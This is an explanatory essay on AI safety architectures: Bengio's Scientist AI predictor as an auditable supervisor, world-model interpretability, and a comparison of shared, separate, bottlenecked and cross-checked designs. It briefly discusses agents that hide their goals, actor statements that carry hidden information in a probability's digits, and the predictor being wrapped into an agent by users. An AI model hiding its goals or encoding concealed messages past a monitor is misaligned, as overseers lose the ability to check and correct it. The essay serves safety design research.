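The system has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine answers questions by averaging their predictions using these weights. Suppose one theory, with a weight of 0.7, is that door 12 locks automatically at six o'clock, which makes it 90% likely that the door is locked now. Another, with a weight of 0.3, is that the lock is faulty, which makes it 20% likely. The probability that the door is locked is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

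Keeping several theories matters because a planner that relies on a single learned model may find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Bengio and colleagues also expect the two-part design to need less data. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. A system that has the rules can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows.

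The design also separates facts from claims. If forty people write that door 12 is open, the data record that they wrote it. Whether the door is open is a hidden cause that the system has to infer, and a single outdated notice might explain all forty messages. This is partly meant to avoid the human simulator, by getting answers about the door instead of about what people would say.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argued formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such a system would be safe. Their main requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor can forecast that a push will damage a door, but its training does not favour predictors whose answers save the door.

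Any decisions move into ordinary code that people can audit. Before this code releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system gives no answer and 2% if it answers. The log-odds of harm rise by about 3, so a system with a threshold of 2 would withhold the answer.

The paper proves a limit on the chance that training will produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind this check:

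P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

The theorem doesn't give actual values for R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. If a harmful plan needed twenty false safety judgements, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all twenty would be 10⁻²⁰. But a network's errors needn't be independent, since a single tendency to underestimate one kind of risk could produce all twenty.

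The paper also lists requirements for turning raw text into separate records of facts and claims, but gives no finished method. Tests of the main components may follow, since LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, has announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA to train and evaluate them at scale.

Leaving out the actor doesn't stop people from adding one. As the 2025 paper acknowledges, someone could ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, do it, report the result and ask again. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on the predictor.

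Predictions can also affect the world by themselves. If a trusted system predicts that a shop will run out of batteries, customers may rush to buy them and make the prediction true. If it predicts that the shop won't run out, that may also come true, so accuracy isn't enough to choose between the two predictions. The 2025 design lets people ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The 2026 design leaves the choice to the auditable code.

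### A world model that people can read

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. For example, they could discard everything except the world model and train a new policy to use it, with a goal defined in terms of the diamond itself instead of what the camera shows.

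According to the essay, the world model will probably be easier to read than the rest of the system because many other parts have to look things up in it, which should push it towards a consistent format. But the essay describes the evidence from current language models as mixed. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower fit the change, but its text about Rome didn't mention the tower. This suggests that the model didn't store all its facts about Rome in one place.

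More capable systems may need more unified models. The essay gives the example of an AI that plays chess with someone while arguing with them. A heated argument may explain the person's bad move, so the AI does better if it combines what it learns from the game and the argument. By the same reasoning, an agent that has to discuss its work while doing it has more reason to use one model than an agent that only talks or only works.

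Designers could divide an agent further, into goals, understanding of the situation, planning and the ability to act. Organisations often do this, as when a client sets a goal, a consultant draws up a plan and the client's staff carry it out. For the robot, an office manager could choose the deliveries, a server could keep the map of the building and a separate program could plan the route. People could then test or replace each part separately. But the planning program might still have acquired goals in training, and parts trained together will often work better than parts from different sources.

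### What separation does for reports

The main advantage of separation is that goals can't distort the model through training if the training doesn't use them. Engineers can also test the model by itself. They might compare its predictions for 1,000 doors with what happened, without working out what the robot was trying to achieve.

This protection must also cover the data. Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, so training can't reward a predictor for influencing what people record next. But people who act on its predictions may still collect unbalanced data for its successor, much as the robot that visited only in the afternoon collected misleading data about the morning.

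An accurate model of the world also doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does. If the model correctly gives "locked" as the answer and the robot pushes anyway, we still don't know why it pushed. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing that Scientist AI supervise other systems, because a supervisor can block a harmful action without knowing the reason for it. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. For example, a rule against entering locked rooms might forbid pushing on the door, so the supervisor could block the push to be safe. Bengio and colleagues add that the supervisor must be at least as capable as the system it supervises, and that agents that hide their goals need more research.

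Separate models can also come to disagree. Suppose the building's owner replaces a broken lock on door 12. The actor adjusts after a few failed pushes, while the reporting model, which engineers trained on last year's records, still gives the old answer. Engineers could include recent observations with every question, but this works only if they include the relevant ones.

Training two models on the same facts is also wasteful, especially when answering a question and choosing an action both depend on whether a door is locked. A shared representation avoids this duplication, and engineers can keep some training signals from changing it, as they do in knowledge insulation.

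However, if engineers train a representation only for prediction, it may leave out details the actor needs. They may then give the actor its own camera feed, which it may come to rely on. Suppose the readable world model represents door 12 as locked, but the camera shows light under the door. If lit rooms were usually open during training, the actor may push anyway. Reading or editing the world model would then reveal little about what the robot would do.

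A *readable bottleneck* removes the camera feed, so the actor receives only statements that people can read. Causal self-talk came close to this by resetting the agent's memory and leaving only its message. But if one training signal shapes both the statements and the actor, the statements could still carry hidden information. For example, the last two digits of a probability of 0.8137 might encode the light under the door. Engineers could prevent this by rounding the number to 0.8 and training the statements only for accuracy.

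A bottleneck can also reduce skill, because some useful information is hard to put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that many precise answers will remain hard to interpret. They compare such answers to a physicist's quick sense of how water will flow, which the physicist may not be able to explain. They would let people ask for increasingly detailed explanations. In the 2026 design, explanations can also feed into the predictions, so training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. But the predictor can also answer without an explanation, and the paper acknowledges that some of the predictor's internal beliefs might not be expressible as statements.

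Designers could instead keep two models and compare them before each risky action. Suppose each model is wrong about whether a door is locked for 5% of doors. If their errors are independent, the models disagree about 9.5% of doors and are both wrong about only 0.25%. But suppose a dirty camera makes both models wrong about the same 3% of doors, and only their remaining errors are independent. Then they are both wrong about slightly more than 3% of doors, and comparing them won't reveal those errors. When the models disagree, the robot still has to look again or ask someone, because the disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

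### What designers can take from the brain

The human evidence somewhat supports using different formats for different jobs, such as grasping a cup and describing it later. It also supports letting the parts exchange information, as DF's trouble with the T-shaped hole suggests. Hjelm (2019), in *Human Visual Understanding for Cognition and Manipulation*, introduces roboticists to the two visual pathways but calls the division a simplified model and cites plenty of evidence that the pathways share information. For example, people grasp an object differently depending on what it is and what they plan to do with it.

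The experiments with swapped photographs and split-brain patients show that a person can explain an action fluently without access to its cause. An engineer who attaches a language module to a separate actor could build a machine that does the same. Hjelm warns roboticists against relying on how their own thinking seems to them. One early theory held that people recognise objects by breaking them into simple parts, such as cones and cylinders. Hjelm notes that this theory originally had no experimental data behind it and suggests that it reflects how people reason and communicate about objects.

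These findings don't give designers a blueprint. Researchers still dispute much of the human evidence, and many of the details come from studies of monkeys, which researchers apply to humans by assuming that human brains have equivalent areas.

Theories of the brain can also support opposite design choices. The theory of two visual streams suggests separate systems, while *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* cites Dehaene's theory of a shared workspace as a reason to expect a single world model.

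Brains and artificial networks also face different constraints. Nerve fibres are slow and take up space. Engineers can copy a network, reset its memory and choose which errors change which parameters, but no animal can do the equivalent with its brain. Designers also want reports that outsiders can check, which animals faced little evolutionary pressure to produce. Designers can try arrangements found in the brain, but only tests on the artificial agent can show whether they work there.

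### Four designs compared

The best choice depends on which failure would do the most harm. A robot that makes many quick, harmless movements can probably manage with a shared state. Cross-checks cause delays and false alarms, which are easier to justify before an irreversible action.

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared state:** answers and actions use one representation | Separate copies of a fact drifting apart; learning the same fact twice | One error can spoil both the answer and the action. Rewards can distort the state unless engineers block the gradients. The actor may ignore part of the state. |
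| **Separate modules:** one model for answers and another for actions | Rewards for actions distorting the reporting model through its training; one faulty model spoiling both outputs | A correct answer may not explain the action. The models can drift apart, and bad data can mislead both. |
| **Readable bottleneck:** the actor receives only statements that people can read | The actor relying on a separate camera feed or a hidden memory | The statements may be false, omit details the actor needs or carry hidden codes. People still may not know why the actor chose as it did. |
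| **Separate modules with cross-checks:** the agent compares its models before risky actions | Many errors that affect only one model, if the agent stops when the models disagree | Shared errors go unnoticed. The agent has to resolve disagreements and pay for the extra computing and delay. |
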